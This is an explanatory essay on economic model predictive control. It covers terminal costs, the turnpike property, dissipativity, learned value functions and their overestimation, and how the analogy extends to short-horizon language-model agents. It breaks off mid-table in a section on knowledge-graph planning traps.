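Suppose a house uses 10 kWh each night, when electricity costs 10 cents per kWh, and 10 kWh during the day, when it costs 30 cents. The house has a lossless battery that holds 10 kWh, and it can't sell electricity back. Without the battery, electricity costs $4 per 24 hours. Filling the battery each night and using it during the day reduces this to $2.

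A controller that plans one period ahead never fills the battery, because storing energy costs money now and saves nothing within the plan. If the battery is already full at nightfall, the controller empties it. This saves $1 that night, but the household pays $3 for the next day's electricity. A longer plan has the same fault in its last period, because it assigns no value to leftover energy.

One remedy is a terminal cost that credits the plan for each kWh left in the battery:

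| Credit per stored kWh | At night | By day | Cost per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | stores nothing | buys 10 kWh | $4 |
| 20 cents | fills the battery | empties the battery | $2 |
| 40 cents | keeps the battery full | keeps it full and buys 10 kWh | $4 |

Any credit between 10 and 30 cents gives the best result. Below 10 cents, the controller never stores energy. Above 30 cents, it fills the battery once and never discharges it, because the credit for keeping the energy always exceeds the value of using it.

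A required final level can also work, but it has to suit the time of day. If every one-period plan must end with a full battery, the controller again keeps the battery full. If the battery must be full after a night but may be empty after a day, the cost falls to $2. Planning two periods ahead gives the same cost with no terminal condition, because every cheap period comes right before an expensive one. A store that has to carry energy across a week would need a much longer horizon.

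### The turnpike

*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) gives an example in which the stock is money invested in a company. An investment of x returns 5x^0.34 after one period, including the original investment. The owner spends part of the return and reinvests the rest. The benefit in each period is the logarithm of the amount spent, and the stage cost is its negative. The best steady state is an investment of 2.234, which returns 6.572 and leaves 4.337 to spend.

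The best ten-period plan from an investment of 0.5 runs as follows:

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.88 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.17 | 2.04 | 1.62 | 0 |

The investment approaches the best level, stays near it and falls to zero at the end, when the owner spends everything. A twenty-period plan would begin and end in much the same way but spend about ten more periods near 2.23 in the middle. This is the **turnpike property**. However long the horizon, a good plan spends only a limited number of periods away from the best steady state. Economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named it in the 1950s after American toll highways. On a long enough journey, it is worth driving to the highway, staying on it most of the way and leaving it near the destination.

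*Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of the turnpike property. The weaker form limits only the total time a plan spends away from the best steady state. The exponential form also requires the distance from that state to shrink exponentially from either end of the plan towards the middle.

Whether the final departure actually happens depends on the type of horizon. With a fixed deadline, the controller follows the plan to its end and spends everything. This is right if nothing after the deadline matters. With a receding horizon, the end of the plan keeps moving away, so a controller with a long enough horizon never reaches the part where the plan leaves the turnpike. (The distinction matters again for AI agents that stop at a deadline.)

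The departure can still affect the first action if the horizon is short. In the investment example, the best plan reinvests a share of the return that depends only on the number of periods left. A receding-horizon controller always has N periods left, so it reinvests the same share every time:

| Horizon N | Share reinvested | Investment where the loop settles | Spending per period |
|---|---|---|---|
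| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25.4% | 1.434 | 4.218 |
| 3 | 31.3% | 1.971 | 4.326 |
| 4 | 33.1% | 2.146 | 4.336 |
| 5 | 33.7% | 2.204 | 4.337 |
| ∞ | 34.0% | 2.234 | 4.337 |

With N = 1, the owner spends everything at once and has nothing afterwards. From N = 2 onwards, each extra step of planning shrinks the gap between the owner's investment and the best one to about a third of its previous size. The loss in spending shrinks even faster, from 2.8% at N = 2 to 0.25% at N = 3.

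### Dissipativity as bookkeeping

The investment can temporarily yield more than 4.337 to spend, but only by using up the stock. **Dissipativity** makes this precise. Rawlings and colleagues explain it by analogy with a mechanical system, whose stored energy can rise by no more than the work done on it, and rises by less if there is friction.

In economic MPC, the extra cost of a step compared with the best steady state takes the place of the work. The system is dissipative if there is a **storage function** λ, a kind of book value for each state, such that

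λ(x⁺) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − ℓ(xₛ, uₛ)

where xₛ and uₛ are the state and action at the best steady state. To build up book value, the controller must pay at least that much extra. To run more cheaply than the best steady state, it must draw down at least as much book value as it saves. The system is **strictly dissipative** if some value is also lost at every step away from xₛ, and more is lost the further away the state is.

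In the investment example, a suitable book value is 0.2306 per unit invested. Spending the whole return at the best steady state raises that period's benefit by 0.416 but uses up an investment with a book value of 0.515, so an owner who continues loses about 0.10. If the plan ends there and the remaining investment is given no value, the same choice is a gain of 0.416.

The turnpike property follows from this accounting. Every period away from the best steady state loses some value, and running down the stock can make up only a limited amount of that loss. A plan that stays away too long therefore does worse than one that goes to the best steady state and remains there. A detour in the middle of the plan isn't worthwhile either, because the plan must later rebuild whatever stock it uses. At the end, the plan can run down the stock without having to rebuild it.

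The argument requires the book value to have a lower limit. If the book value could fall without limit, a controller could keep gaining by moving ever further away.

Finding a storage function can be difficult. If the model is linear and the stage cost is strictly convex, a linear function works as long as the states are bounded. For general nonlinear systems, the computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Grüne suggests the simpler check of solving the planning problem for several starting states and horizons and seeing whether the plans show a turnpike. This gives a good indication but not a proof.

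### What a terminal constraint guarantees

Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings (2012), in *On Average Performance and Stability of Economic Model Predictive Control*, analysed both the average cost of economic MPC and its stability. If every plan must end at the best steady state, the controller's long-run average cost is no higher than the cost of staying there. This result doesn't require dissipativity, and its proof uses the familiar shifted plan:

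1. After one step, the controller can keep the unused part of its old plan and add one step at the steady state. Recursive feasibility follows too.
2. The shifted plan drops the stage cost just paid and adds ℓ(xₛ, uₛ). The best new plan costs no more than this.
3. Summed over t steps, the stage costs paid are therefore at most t times ℓ(xₛ, uₛ), plus the fall in the optimal plan cost from the first step to the last.
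4. The stage costs have a lower limit, so the plan cost can fall only by a limited amount. Divided by t, that amount shrinks to zero.

The guarantee assumes an accurate model and a starting state from which the plan can reach the steady state within its horizon. It also doesn't imply that the system settles. For some systems, cycling costs less than any steady state, and an economic controller may then destabilise a steady state that was stable without it. In the simple case of the battery, the best steady state is a constant charge, which costs $4 per 24 hours, while cycling costs $2.

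For such systems, the constraint can require plans to end on a good repeating cycle. The average cost is then no higher than the cycle's. Rawlings tests this on a simulated building with two chillers and a tank for storing cold. When the tank started empty, economic MPC had a total cost of 161.5, compared with 167.4 for a controller that tracked the same cycle.

Plant operators may still prefer steady operation, and some equipment isn't designed for constant change. Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings, in *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC*, propose ways to make the system settle, with some loss of average performance.

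With strict dissipativity, the terminal constraint also gives stability, under mild continuity conditions. Suppose we add λ(x) − λ(x⁺) to every stage cost. Over a whole plan, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving λ at the start minus λ at the end. The start is given and the constraint fixes the end, so every plan's cost changes by the same amount and the best plan stays the same. But strict dissipativity makes the adjusted stage cost lowest at the best steady state, as in tracking MPC, so the earlier stability proof applies. The designer needs to know only that a suitable λ exists, not what it is.

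### Why the slope of the terminal cost matters

Without a terminal constraint, the book value at the end of the plan, λ(x(N)), is no longer fixed, so the original objective rewards the controller for running it down. A terminal cost of −λ would cancel this reward exactly, but λ is usually unknown.

Zanon and Faulwasser (2018) showed in *Economic MPC without terminal constraints* that the slope of λ at the best steady state is often enough. This slope is the value of a small amount of extra stock. The calculation that finds the best steady state also gives the slope, as a Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the optimal cost changes when a constraint shifts slightly. A linear terminal cost with this slope cancels the reward for small departures. The remainder depends on the curvature of λ, which matters little near the best steady state.

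In the investment example, λ is a straight line, so the correction is exact. The terminal cost credits each unit left invested with 0.2306, and a controller with N = 2 then settles at 2.234 instead of 1.434. Even with the right credit, the horizon must be long enough. With N = 1, the investment stays at 2.234 if it starts there, but if it starts at 2, it slips to 1.99, then 1.98, and eventually runs out.

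Zanon and Faulwasser also proved that the correction is often necessary. If the slope isn't zero and the problem meets certain regularity conditions, a controller without terminal conditions can't settle at the best steady state, and leaves it even if it starts there. An ordinary tracking controller that settles there has a lower average cost than the economic controller, even though the economic controller minimises the actual cost. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the remaining error shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows and is proportional to the error in the slope. In a simulated chemical reactor with a three-minute horizon, leaving out the correction reduced performance by 1.49% on average.

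Faulwasser and Zanon (2020), in *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?*, compared the options on a smaller reactor model. When plans had to end at the best steady state, the controller needed a horizon of seven steps to cover all the feasible starting states. With the linear terminal cost, it needed only one. With no terminal condition, the reactor settled near the best steady state but not at it, and the distance was below 0.076e^(−0.29N) for a horizon of N steps. At N = 10 this bound is about 0.004, while the best value of the concentrations is 0.5.

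The correct slope isn't always sufficient. Grüne uses the system x⁺ = 2x + u with a stage cost of u² alone, and constrains the state to lie between −2 and 2. The best steady state and the correct slope there are both zero, so a linear terminal cost changes nothing. Each plan reduces control effort by letting the state drift out to a limit at the end. With N = 5 the closed loop settles about 0.19 from zero, and with N = 10 about 0.006. Grüne and Zanon therefore add to the linear term a penalty that grows with distance from the best steady state. If the penalty is steep enough, it compensates for the curvature of λ, and the designer can choose its weight by simulating the closed loop.

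### Terminal conditions from an existing policy

Terminal conditions based on a steady state are of little use if no steady state performs well. Msaad and McAllister (2026), in *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients*, use a simple existing control rule instead, which they call the guiding policy. Their method works as follows:

1. Simulate the policy for N steps from the starting state. The state it reaches is the first centre for the terminal set.
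2. Find the cheapest N-step plan that ends within a distance τ of the centre. The terminal cost is a weight ρ times the remaining distance.
3. Apply the plan's first action.
4. Simulate one step of the policy from the end of that plan. The result is the next centre.

The controller always has a valid next plan, because it can follow the rest of the old one and then take one step of the policy. The centre moves with the system and can follow a changing price, unlike a fixed target.

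The performance guarantee depends on L, a limit on how steeply the policy's future cost changes from one state to another. If ρ is at least L, or τ is zero, the controller's total cost is no higher than the policy's. Otherwise, the possible excess grows with (L − ρ)τ. The guarantee assumes an accurate model and a finite total cost for the policy. For a system that buys energy forever, the total is finite only if later costs are discounted.

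Msaad and McAllister tested the method on a simulated energy system with constant demand and a changing electricity price. The system has a small battery that is 99% efficient and a large one that is 95% efficient and has 14 times the capacity. The simulation covers 24 days in half-hour steps, and both MPC controllers plan one day ahead. The guiding policy uses only the large battery, which it charges when the price is below 2 and discharges otherwise.

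| Controller | Total cost | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MPC, no terminal condition | 78,104 | 54.6% |
| Guiding policy alone | 70,532 | 39.6% |
| Policy-guided MPC | 53,245 | 5.4% |
| Optimum, planning all 24 days at once | 50,527 | – |

The standard controller almost never charged the large battery. Within a single day the small battery is the better choice because it wastes less energy, and the large battery's advantage, storing energy for longer, lies mostly beyond the horizon. As a result, the standard controller cost more than a rule that only compares the current price with a threshold.

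Policy-guided MPC used the same one-day horizon and price information, but the policy also gave it the threshold of 2, a rough indication of when energy is cheap enough to store. The policy kept the large battery in use, and the optimisation improved the decisions within each day. The size of the improvement was measured in a single example with a well-chosen threshold, and Msaad and McAllister leave robustness to disturbances for future work.

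## How accurate must a terminal cost be, and can it be learned?

A designer who has no formula for the terminal cost can estimate the cost from data. The estimate can be rough because planning a few steps ahead corrects many of its errors, and game-playing programs and robot controllers already rely on this correction. But an optimiser that compares many plans tends to pick one whose terminal cost has been underestimated, and the decrease condition is hard to check for a learned function.

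### The value function in reinforcement learning

In **reinforcement learning**, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a low total cost. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning and MPC as two ways of approximately solving the same problem.

In reinforcement learning, the value function usually differs slightly from the cost-to-go. Researchers often count rewards instead of costs, so a high value corresponds to a low cost-to-go. They also multiply a cost k steps away by γᵏ, where the **discount factor** γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.98, a cost 35 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Many methods also estimate the value of the program's current **policy**, its rule for choosing actions, rather than that of the best possible policy.

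A program can learn a value function without a model. Suppose it is in state S, pays a stage cost ℓ and arrives in state S⁺. By Bellman's equation, V(S) should be close to ℓ + γV(S⁺). **Temporal-difference learning** moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards this figure:

V(S) ← V(S) + α[ℓ + γV(S⁺) − V(S)]

If the current estimate of the cost-to-go in the one-number system without discounting is 20x², the estimate at x = 1 is 20. From there, the program applies u = −1.516, which incurs a cost of 23.98 and moves the system to x = 0.484, where the estimate is 4.69. These add up to 28.67, so the estimate of 20 was too low. With α = 0.1, it rises to 20.87. After many such corrections, the estimates settle near the true values. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network stores the estimates and also provides them for states between those the program has visited.

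If a model is available, an MPC controller can help to train its own terminal cost. Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, did this for an industrial robot arm:

1. Sample many starting states.
2. From each one, solve a short planning problem with the current network as the terminal cost.
3. Train the network to reproduce the costs of the resulting plans.
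4. Repeat with the new network.

After 500 rounds, which took 3 hours and 20 minutes, the arm had to move back and forth past a thin rod as a test. Without a terminal cost, the controller repeatedly directed the arm underneath the rod, and the arm got stuck. With the learned terminal cost, the controller lifted the arm over the rod, although this path had a higher cost at first.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known planner of this kind. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It searches through possible moves and replies, then uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. Bertsekas (2024) points out in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that this is very similar to MPC with a learned terminal cost. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, had the same structure. TD-MPC2, a more recent method tested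 mainly on simulated robots, learns the model as well as the value function.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose the learned value differs from the true optimal value by at most ε at every state. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a bound on how much reward an N-step planner can lose as a result. If the model is exact and the planner finds the best plan, its total discounted reward falls short of the optimum by at most

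2γᴺε / (1 − γᴺ)

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives the same formula. The factor γᴺ is the weight the plan gives the terminal value, and the 2 appears because the planner may overrate the ending it chooses by ε and underrate the best one by ε.

However, Sikchi and colleagues' proof assumes that the planner carries out all N actions before it plans again. An MPC controller replans after every action, so it relies on the faulty value N times as often. A bound for this case follows from an older result by Singh and Yee, that a one-step planner loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). An N-step planner behaves like a one-step planner whose terminal value has already gone through N − 1 Bellman updates, and each update shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. The loss is therefore at most

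2γᴺε / (1 − γ)

The two bounds differ greatly when γ is close to 1. The table gives them for γ = 0.98, as multiples of ε:

| Horizon N | Carry out the whole plan | Replan after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 98 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 90.4 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 66.8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 13.3 |

Both columns describe the worst case, and with an exact model there are no surprises for replanning to correct. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that replanning makes control worse.

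A planner without a terminal value in effect estimates that value as zero everywhere. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* notes that the error ε can then be as large as the highest single-step reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 50 times that reward when γ = 0.98. Even a poor estimate may have a much smaller error.

Sikchi and colleagues' full theorem adds terms for model errors and suboptimal plans. They conclude that planning helps when errors in the value function outweigh errors in the model, which they expect when data are scarce.

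The bound is also pessimistic because it counts every error, although only errors that alter the comparison between plans matter. Adding the same number to the value of every state, for example, makes ε larger but doesn't change which plan is best. Alavilli, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation*, trained a value function that severely underestimated the value of all terrain but correctly ranked smooth ground above rough ground. Their planner adds this value to a term for the distance to the goal, so the scale matters as well as the ranking, and they recalibrated the value function with the rewards from recorded drives. In simulation, the vehicle then exceeded a limit on sudden vertical movement 23 times over 64 routes, compared with 387 times for a standard planner. The comparison favours their method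 somewhat, because its training penalised such movement directly, while the standard planner penalised only steep pitch.

### Planning as a Newton step

Bertsekas gives a more encouraging account of why rough terminal costs work. It applies without discounting, where the bounds above become infinite.

For the one-number system, Bellman's equation reduces to the Riccati equation from earlier,

p = 1 + 40p/(10 + p)

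whose positive solution is 31.32. **Newton's method** solves such an equation by guessing a value of p, replacing the curve on the right-hand side with its tangent at that point, and solving the resulting linear equation. The solution becomes the next guess. Bertsekas shows that a one-step planner does this implicitly. If its terminal weight is the guess, the weight in its actual total cost is the result of one Newton step.

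The reason is that every rule of the form u = Lx has a straight line of its own:

p = (2 + L)²p + 1 + 10L²

Its solution is the total cost of following that rule forever from x = 1, provided the rule is stable. The curve in Bellman's equation follows the lowest of these lines at each p. The best rule for a planner with terminal weight p is the one whose line is tangent to the curve at p. The slope of that tangent, 400/(10 + p)², is the square of the factor by which the planner multiplies the state at each step.

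Suppose the terminal weight is 15.66, half the ideal. At that weight, the curve has a height of 25.41 and a slope of 0.608. The tangent line at that point reaches a height equal to the weight at 40.5, so the one-step planner's total cost is 40.5x², compared with an optimum of 31.3x².

Each extra step of planning applies one ordinary Bellman update before the Newton step. With N = 2, the weight of 15.66 first becomes 25.41, and the Newton step from there gives 31.7. Doubling the horizon thus reduces the excess cost from 29% to about 1%. The table shows the total cost from x = 1 for several errors in the terminal weight:

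| Terminal weight, relative to the ideal | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | infinite | 35.1 | 31.5 |
| 50% | 40.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| 75% | 32.1 | 31.4 | 31.3 |
| 100% | 31.3 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| 200% | 33.3 | 31.4 | 31.3 |

Close to the solution, the error after a Newton step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. A terminal weight 10% too low raises the one-step planner's cost by only 0.3%, and one 5% too low raises it by less than 0.1%. Far from the solution, this relationship no longer holds. The slope of the tangent reaches 1 at a weight of 10, and a one-step planner is unstable at that weight or below. With N = 2 the planner is stable if the weight exceeds 2.9, with N = 3 if it exceeds 0.5, and with N = 4 at any weight, even zero. The table also shows that overestimating the cost-to-go in this system is safer than underestimating it by the same factor.

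Bertsekas argues that the same general conclusions apply to nonlinear systems and to systems with limits on actions or random disturbances, although the mathematics is harder and the set of terminal costs that give stability is no longer a simple interval. With several state variables, the terminal cost must also have roughly the right shape, as the earlier example from Bitmead and colleagues showed.

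AlphaZero and TD-Gammon illustrate the gain from planning. AlphaZero's network can propose a move without any search, but the program plays much better when it searches. TD-Gammon improved greatly when its designer added rollouts of all or part of the rest of a game. Bertsekas concludes that planning contributes more to the quality of play than training does. The gain was smaller in Jordana and colleagues' tests. With a learned terminal cost, the total cost of swinging up a simulated pendulum was 4.57 with a one-step horizon, 4.50 with ten steps and 4.41 with twenty.

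### A truck in simulated traffic

Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, compared several terminal costs for a simulated truck on a three-lane highway. The highway has about 30 vehicles per kilometre, which react to the truck and to one another. Every 0.2 seconds, the controller chooses an acceleration and decides whether to change lanes. It plans one to five steps ahead, or at most one second. The stage cost penalises deviations from 25 metres per second, acceleration, lane changes, driving in the left lanes, unsafe gaps and, most heavily, collisions.

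The learned terminal cost comes from a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward for each possible action. The reward is the negative of the controller's stage cost, so the terminal cost is the negative of the best action's value. Hamze and colleagues trained the network with exact measurements and tested each controller with noisy measurements of the surrounding vehicles, in 100 episodes of up to five minutes. For comparison, they used rollouts, which calculate the terminal cost by simulating a simple driving policy for 10 or 20 further steps.

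The table gives the average cost per step, with the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision in brackets:

| Horizon N | No terminal cost | Learned terminal cost | 10-step rollout | 20-step rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234,519 (86%) | 1,475 (0%) | 65,159 (39%) | 65,150 (43%) |
| 2 | 1,769 (0%) | 585 (0%) | 1,072 (0%) | 5,851 (3%) |
| 3 | 830 (0%) | 329 (0%) | 3,261 (1%) | 6,395 (4%) |
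| 4 | 1,259 (0%) | 979 (0%) | 3,978 (2%) | 5,129 (4%) |
| 5 | 754 (0%) | 1,872 (1%) | 2,499 (1%) | 2,390 (2%) |

With a one-step horizon and no terminal cost, the truck stayed at 25 metres per second as it approached slower vehicles, and 86% of episodes ended in a collision. The learned terminal cost eliminated these collisions because the network predicted high future costs when the truck was close behind a slow vehicle. But extending the horizon to two steps also eliminated them, without any learning.

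The lowest average cost with the learned terminal cost was 329, at N = 3, compared with 754 without a terminal cost, at N = 5. Chance could plausibly account for this gap, because costs varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 1,488 and 2,019. A single collision in 100 episodes also adds about 670 to the average. In noise-free runs, the learned terminal cost gave an average of 257 at N = 2 but 1,015 at N = 3, where there was one collision. The lowest average without a terminal cost in those runs was 448, again at N = 5.

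At N = 5, the learned version had one collision in the noisy runs and two in the noise-free ones. The noisy collision accounts for only 668 of the average cost of 1,872, so most of the deterioration came from unsafe gaps. One possible reason is that the network evaluates predicted traffic. The controller assumes that every other vehicle keeps its lane and current acceleration, and this assumption becomes less accurate as the plan gets longer.

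The shorter horizon didn't save computing time either. The controller has to run the network for every final state it might reach, so the learned version took 92 milliseconds per decision at N = 3, while the controller without a terminal cost took 17.5 at N = 5. Both met the 200-millisecond limit. The learned version also drove more slowly, at 21.1 metres per second instead of 22.6, which may explain part of its larger safety margins.

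Hamze and colleagues also let the network drive by itself, taking its highest-rated action at every step. This gave a cost of 551 with no collisions. Adding one or two steps of planning therefore made the result worse, and only the three-step planner clearly improved on it. Bertsekas's analysis predicts that planning will improve the result, but it assumes that the planner and the terminal cost share a model and objective. Here the planner used a simplified traffic model and kept larger gaps to allow for noise, which the network had not encountered in training.

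The stage cost used in training must also have the same scale as the planner's. When Hamze and colleagues trained networks with a heavier penalty on speed deviations than the planner used, the terminal cost was on a different scale from the rest of the plan. Training went smoothly, but the combined controller performed worse.

Rollouts improved the one-step controller but caused collisions at longer horizons, where the controller without a terminal cost had none. From N = 2 onwards, simulating 20 steps led to more collisions than simulating 10. The gap was larger in the noise-free runs, where collision rates were 7% to 15% with 20 steps and 1% to 3% with 10. The simulated drivers never changed lanes, so the rollouts made the future look safer than it was, and longer rollouts added more of this error. Köhler and Allgöwer's method also simulates a tail, but it benefits from a longer one because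 it assumes an accurate model and a rule that brings the system to its target.

### How planning exploits overestimated values

A planner compares many possible endings and chooses the one with the highest estimated value, so when the estimates contain errors, it favours endings that the value function overrates. Suppose 100 endings are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero. The highest estimate will still be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. A stronger optimiser that searches more endings increases this overestimate.

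Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the problem in TD-MPC2. They compared its value estimates with the rewards its policy actually obtained, averaged over 100 episodes:

| Simulated task | Number of action variables | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

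Selection during planning explains only part of the overestimation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, overestimates tend to be corrected because the program goes to the overrated state, receives less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. This correction often fails in TD-MPC2 because the value function estimates the reward from following a learned policy, but the planner chooses the actions that generate the training data. The planner may avoid states that the policy would visit, so the program never corrects its overestimates of them. Lin and colleagues call this **policy mismatch**.

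Their example is a small network of states with two possible end states, one of whose value the program overestimates. From a starting point on the left, a one-step planner always takes the best route, collects a reward of 10 and never visits the overestimated end state, so the error remains. From a starting point on the right, the same planner then heads for the overestimated state and gets a poor result. A program that went wherever the value estimate was highest would have visited that state early and corrected the error.

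The mismatch can also grow during training, because the faulty value function shapes the next policy, which may differ even more from what the planner does. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the planner's performance and the policy's. The bound allows the gap to widen from round to round, though they describe it as quite loose.

Their remedy, which changes fewer than ten lines of TD-MPC2's code, adds a term to the policy's training that rewards actions similar to those the planner took. The value function then evaluates fewer actions that are missing from the data. This greatly reduced the overestimates in all four tasks above. On a set of humanoid movement tasks, it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average reward, but on seven other difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids the average gain was slight. In two tasks, a version whose policy only imitated the planner did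 almost as well, which suggests that staying close to the data mattered more than the details of the method.

Sikchi and colleagues had described the same mismatch in 2020, calling it "actor divergence". They changed the planner instead, keeping its actions close to the policy's. Lin and colleagues object that this makes the planner explore less.

TD-MPC2 performed well on some tasks even though it overestimated values. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the planner's reduced dependence on the terminal value. A longer horizon reduces the effect of a given error, but it does not stop the error from growing during training.

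### Which guarantees survive learning

Limits that apply within the horizon don't depend on the terminal cost, because the optimiser enforces them directly. When Jordana and colleagues turned the rod to angles outside the training data, the learned value function no longer reliably guided the arm around it. The arm sometimes got stuck, but the limits still kept it from hitting the rod. The arm violated the limits slightly when the optimiser ran out of time, but the researchers had allowed for this by treating the arm as slightly thicker than it is.

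Recursive feasibility also holds if the designer computes a control invariant terminal set separately, because the proof of feasibility doesn't use costs. This isn't always possible. Hamze and colleagues point out that no terminal set for the truck can be guaranteed invariant, because other vehicles may enter or leave the space around it at any time.

Stability is more sensitive to error because it depends on the decrease condition, which even a small error can violate. Suppose the terminal cost is within ε of the exact cost-to-go everywhere, with no discounting. The best action at the end of a plan may violate the decrease condition by up to 2ε. The optimal plan cost still falls at every step by at least the stage cost minus 2ε, so the state keeps approaching the target until the stage cost is about 2ε. For the one-number system with ε = 0.01, the state is guaranteed to come within about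 0.15 of zero and stay there, but it may never settle at zero.

Discounting can remove stability even when the value function is exact. In the one-number system, if γ is below about 0.48, the optimal controller for the discounted cost lets the state grow. At γ = 0.4, it multiplies the state by 1.18 at every step, and a longer horizon doesn't help because the terminal cost is already exact for the discounted problem. Jordana and colleagues avoided discounting because the stability guarantees of MPC come from the undiscounted problem. They add that their training procedure has no known convergence guarantee when a neural network stores the values.

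Checking a learned function is also difficult, because a test at many sample states can miss a violation of the decrease condition between them. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) explains that a full check without a model would require trying every possible pair of successive states. The paper instead gives a guarantee that holds with a certain probability and needs only a finite number of samples.

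Several recent papers use a conventional terminal cost and certify a different, learned part of the controller. *Stability of data-driven Koopman MPC with terminal conditions* (2025) proves stability for a controller whose model is learned from data, provided the terminal cost meets the decrease condition on that model. It constructs such a cost from a linear approximation near the target. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) also uses a conventional quadratic terminal cost, with the matching terminal set.

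Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the whole planner with a neural network that imitates it. They treat the difference between the network's action and the planner's as a bounded disturbance, and design the original planner to tolerate disturbances of that size. If the error stays within the bound, the network keeps the planner's guarantees of recursive feasibility and stability. For example, the robust version of the one-number controller described earlier tolerates a disturbance of 0.1 at every step. With no other disturbances, a network's action could therefore differ from the planner's by up to 0.1 without losing these guarantees.

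Without such a margin, accurate imitation isn't enough. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that small approximation errors alone don't generally guarantee that a controller will respect its limits or be stable. A designer can instead keep the optimiser and use a network only to suggest a starting plan. The argument for suboptimal MPC still applies if the controller rejects any suggestion that costs more than its shifted old plan, but the controller must still do some optimisation at every step, which reduces the time saved.

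## Do language-model agents show the same fault, and does the same remedy help?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a command, and receiving the result. An agent that always takes the next action that looks best resembles a controller with a one-step horizon. In experiments on older models, such agents often made an early choice that ruled out success, and simulating a few steps ahead made this less common. Few experiments isolate the effect of a terminal cost, so it is much less clear whether adding one would help further.

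### How far the comparison goes

The parts of the two problems correspond roughly as follows:

| Model predictive control | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| State | The transcript so far, plus the files, web pages or objects the agent can affect |
| Action | A tool call or message |
| Model | A language model's prediction of what an action will lead to |
| Plan | A simulated continuation of several steps |
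| Terminal cost | A score for how promising the last simulated situation is |
| Replanning | Choosing again after each real result |

*LLMPC* (2025) applies this comparison directly. Its planner samples several plans from a language model, picks the best with an explicit cost function, and replans when new information arrives. It did better than a single prompt with examples at controlling a mass on a spring, planning trips and scheduling meetings. But most agent tasks don't come with a cost function or an exact model.

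Language-model agents also lack a compact state whose distance from a target is easy to calculate. An agent's transcript grows at every step and may omit things that matter, such as the contents of a file the agent hasn't opened. Without a measure of distance, it is unclear what staying close to a target would mean.

Often there is no known target either. An agent asked to find the cause of a software bug is done when it finds the cause, but nobody can describe that final state in advance. Stability is then the wrong test, as it is for a batch process. The problems that carry over from control are high total costs and dead ends.

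No one can check the decrease condition either, because a plan might end in too many situations to test, and a language model's score has no fixed relation to the cost of a step.

Some agents can also change their own tools and goals while they work. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) describes five levels of authority an agent can have, from carrying out a fixed policy to revising the objective. Control theory has stability conditions for many of these changes individually, such as requiring a controller to adapt slowly or switch between rules infrequently. But changes that are harmless separately can destabilise a system when combined. Changing the goal also undermines the standard stability proof, which compares the costs of successive plans under the same cost function.

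A language model's plan doesn't have to stop after a fixed number of steps. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) notes that these planners typically write a plan for the whole task each time they plan. Designers therefore adjust how many actions the system carries out before it replans. If such agents are myopic, it may be because they don't evaluate later consequences, even when their plans extend to the end of the task.

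### Traps in a knowledge graph

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested for myopia in a setting that avoids most of these difficulties. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which a link might lead from a film to its director. The answer could be several links away. The researchers gave each agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure. They compared four ways of choosing the next link:

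- **Step-by-step choice** takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- **Beam search** keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total of immediate scores.
- **Lookahead** simulates two steps for each possible link and adds up the scores.
- **FLARE**, the researchers' own method, runs 16 simulations of up to three steps. A language model scores the simulated paths as wholes by comparing them with one another. FLARE averages these scores for each first link, follows the best link and then plans again.

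To measure myopia, Wang and colleagues identified traps at the first step. A trap is a link that has one of the highest immediate scores but makes the answer unreachable or much further away than another link would. The table gives averages over three sets of questions:

| | Step-by-step choice | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
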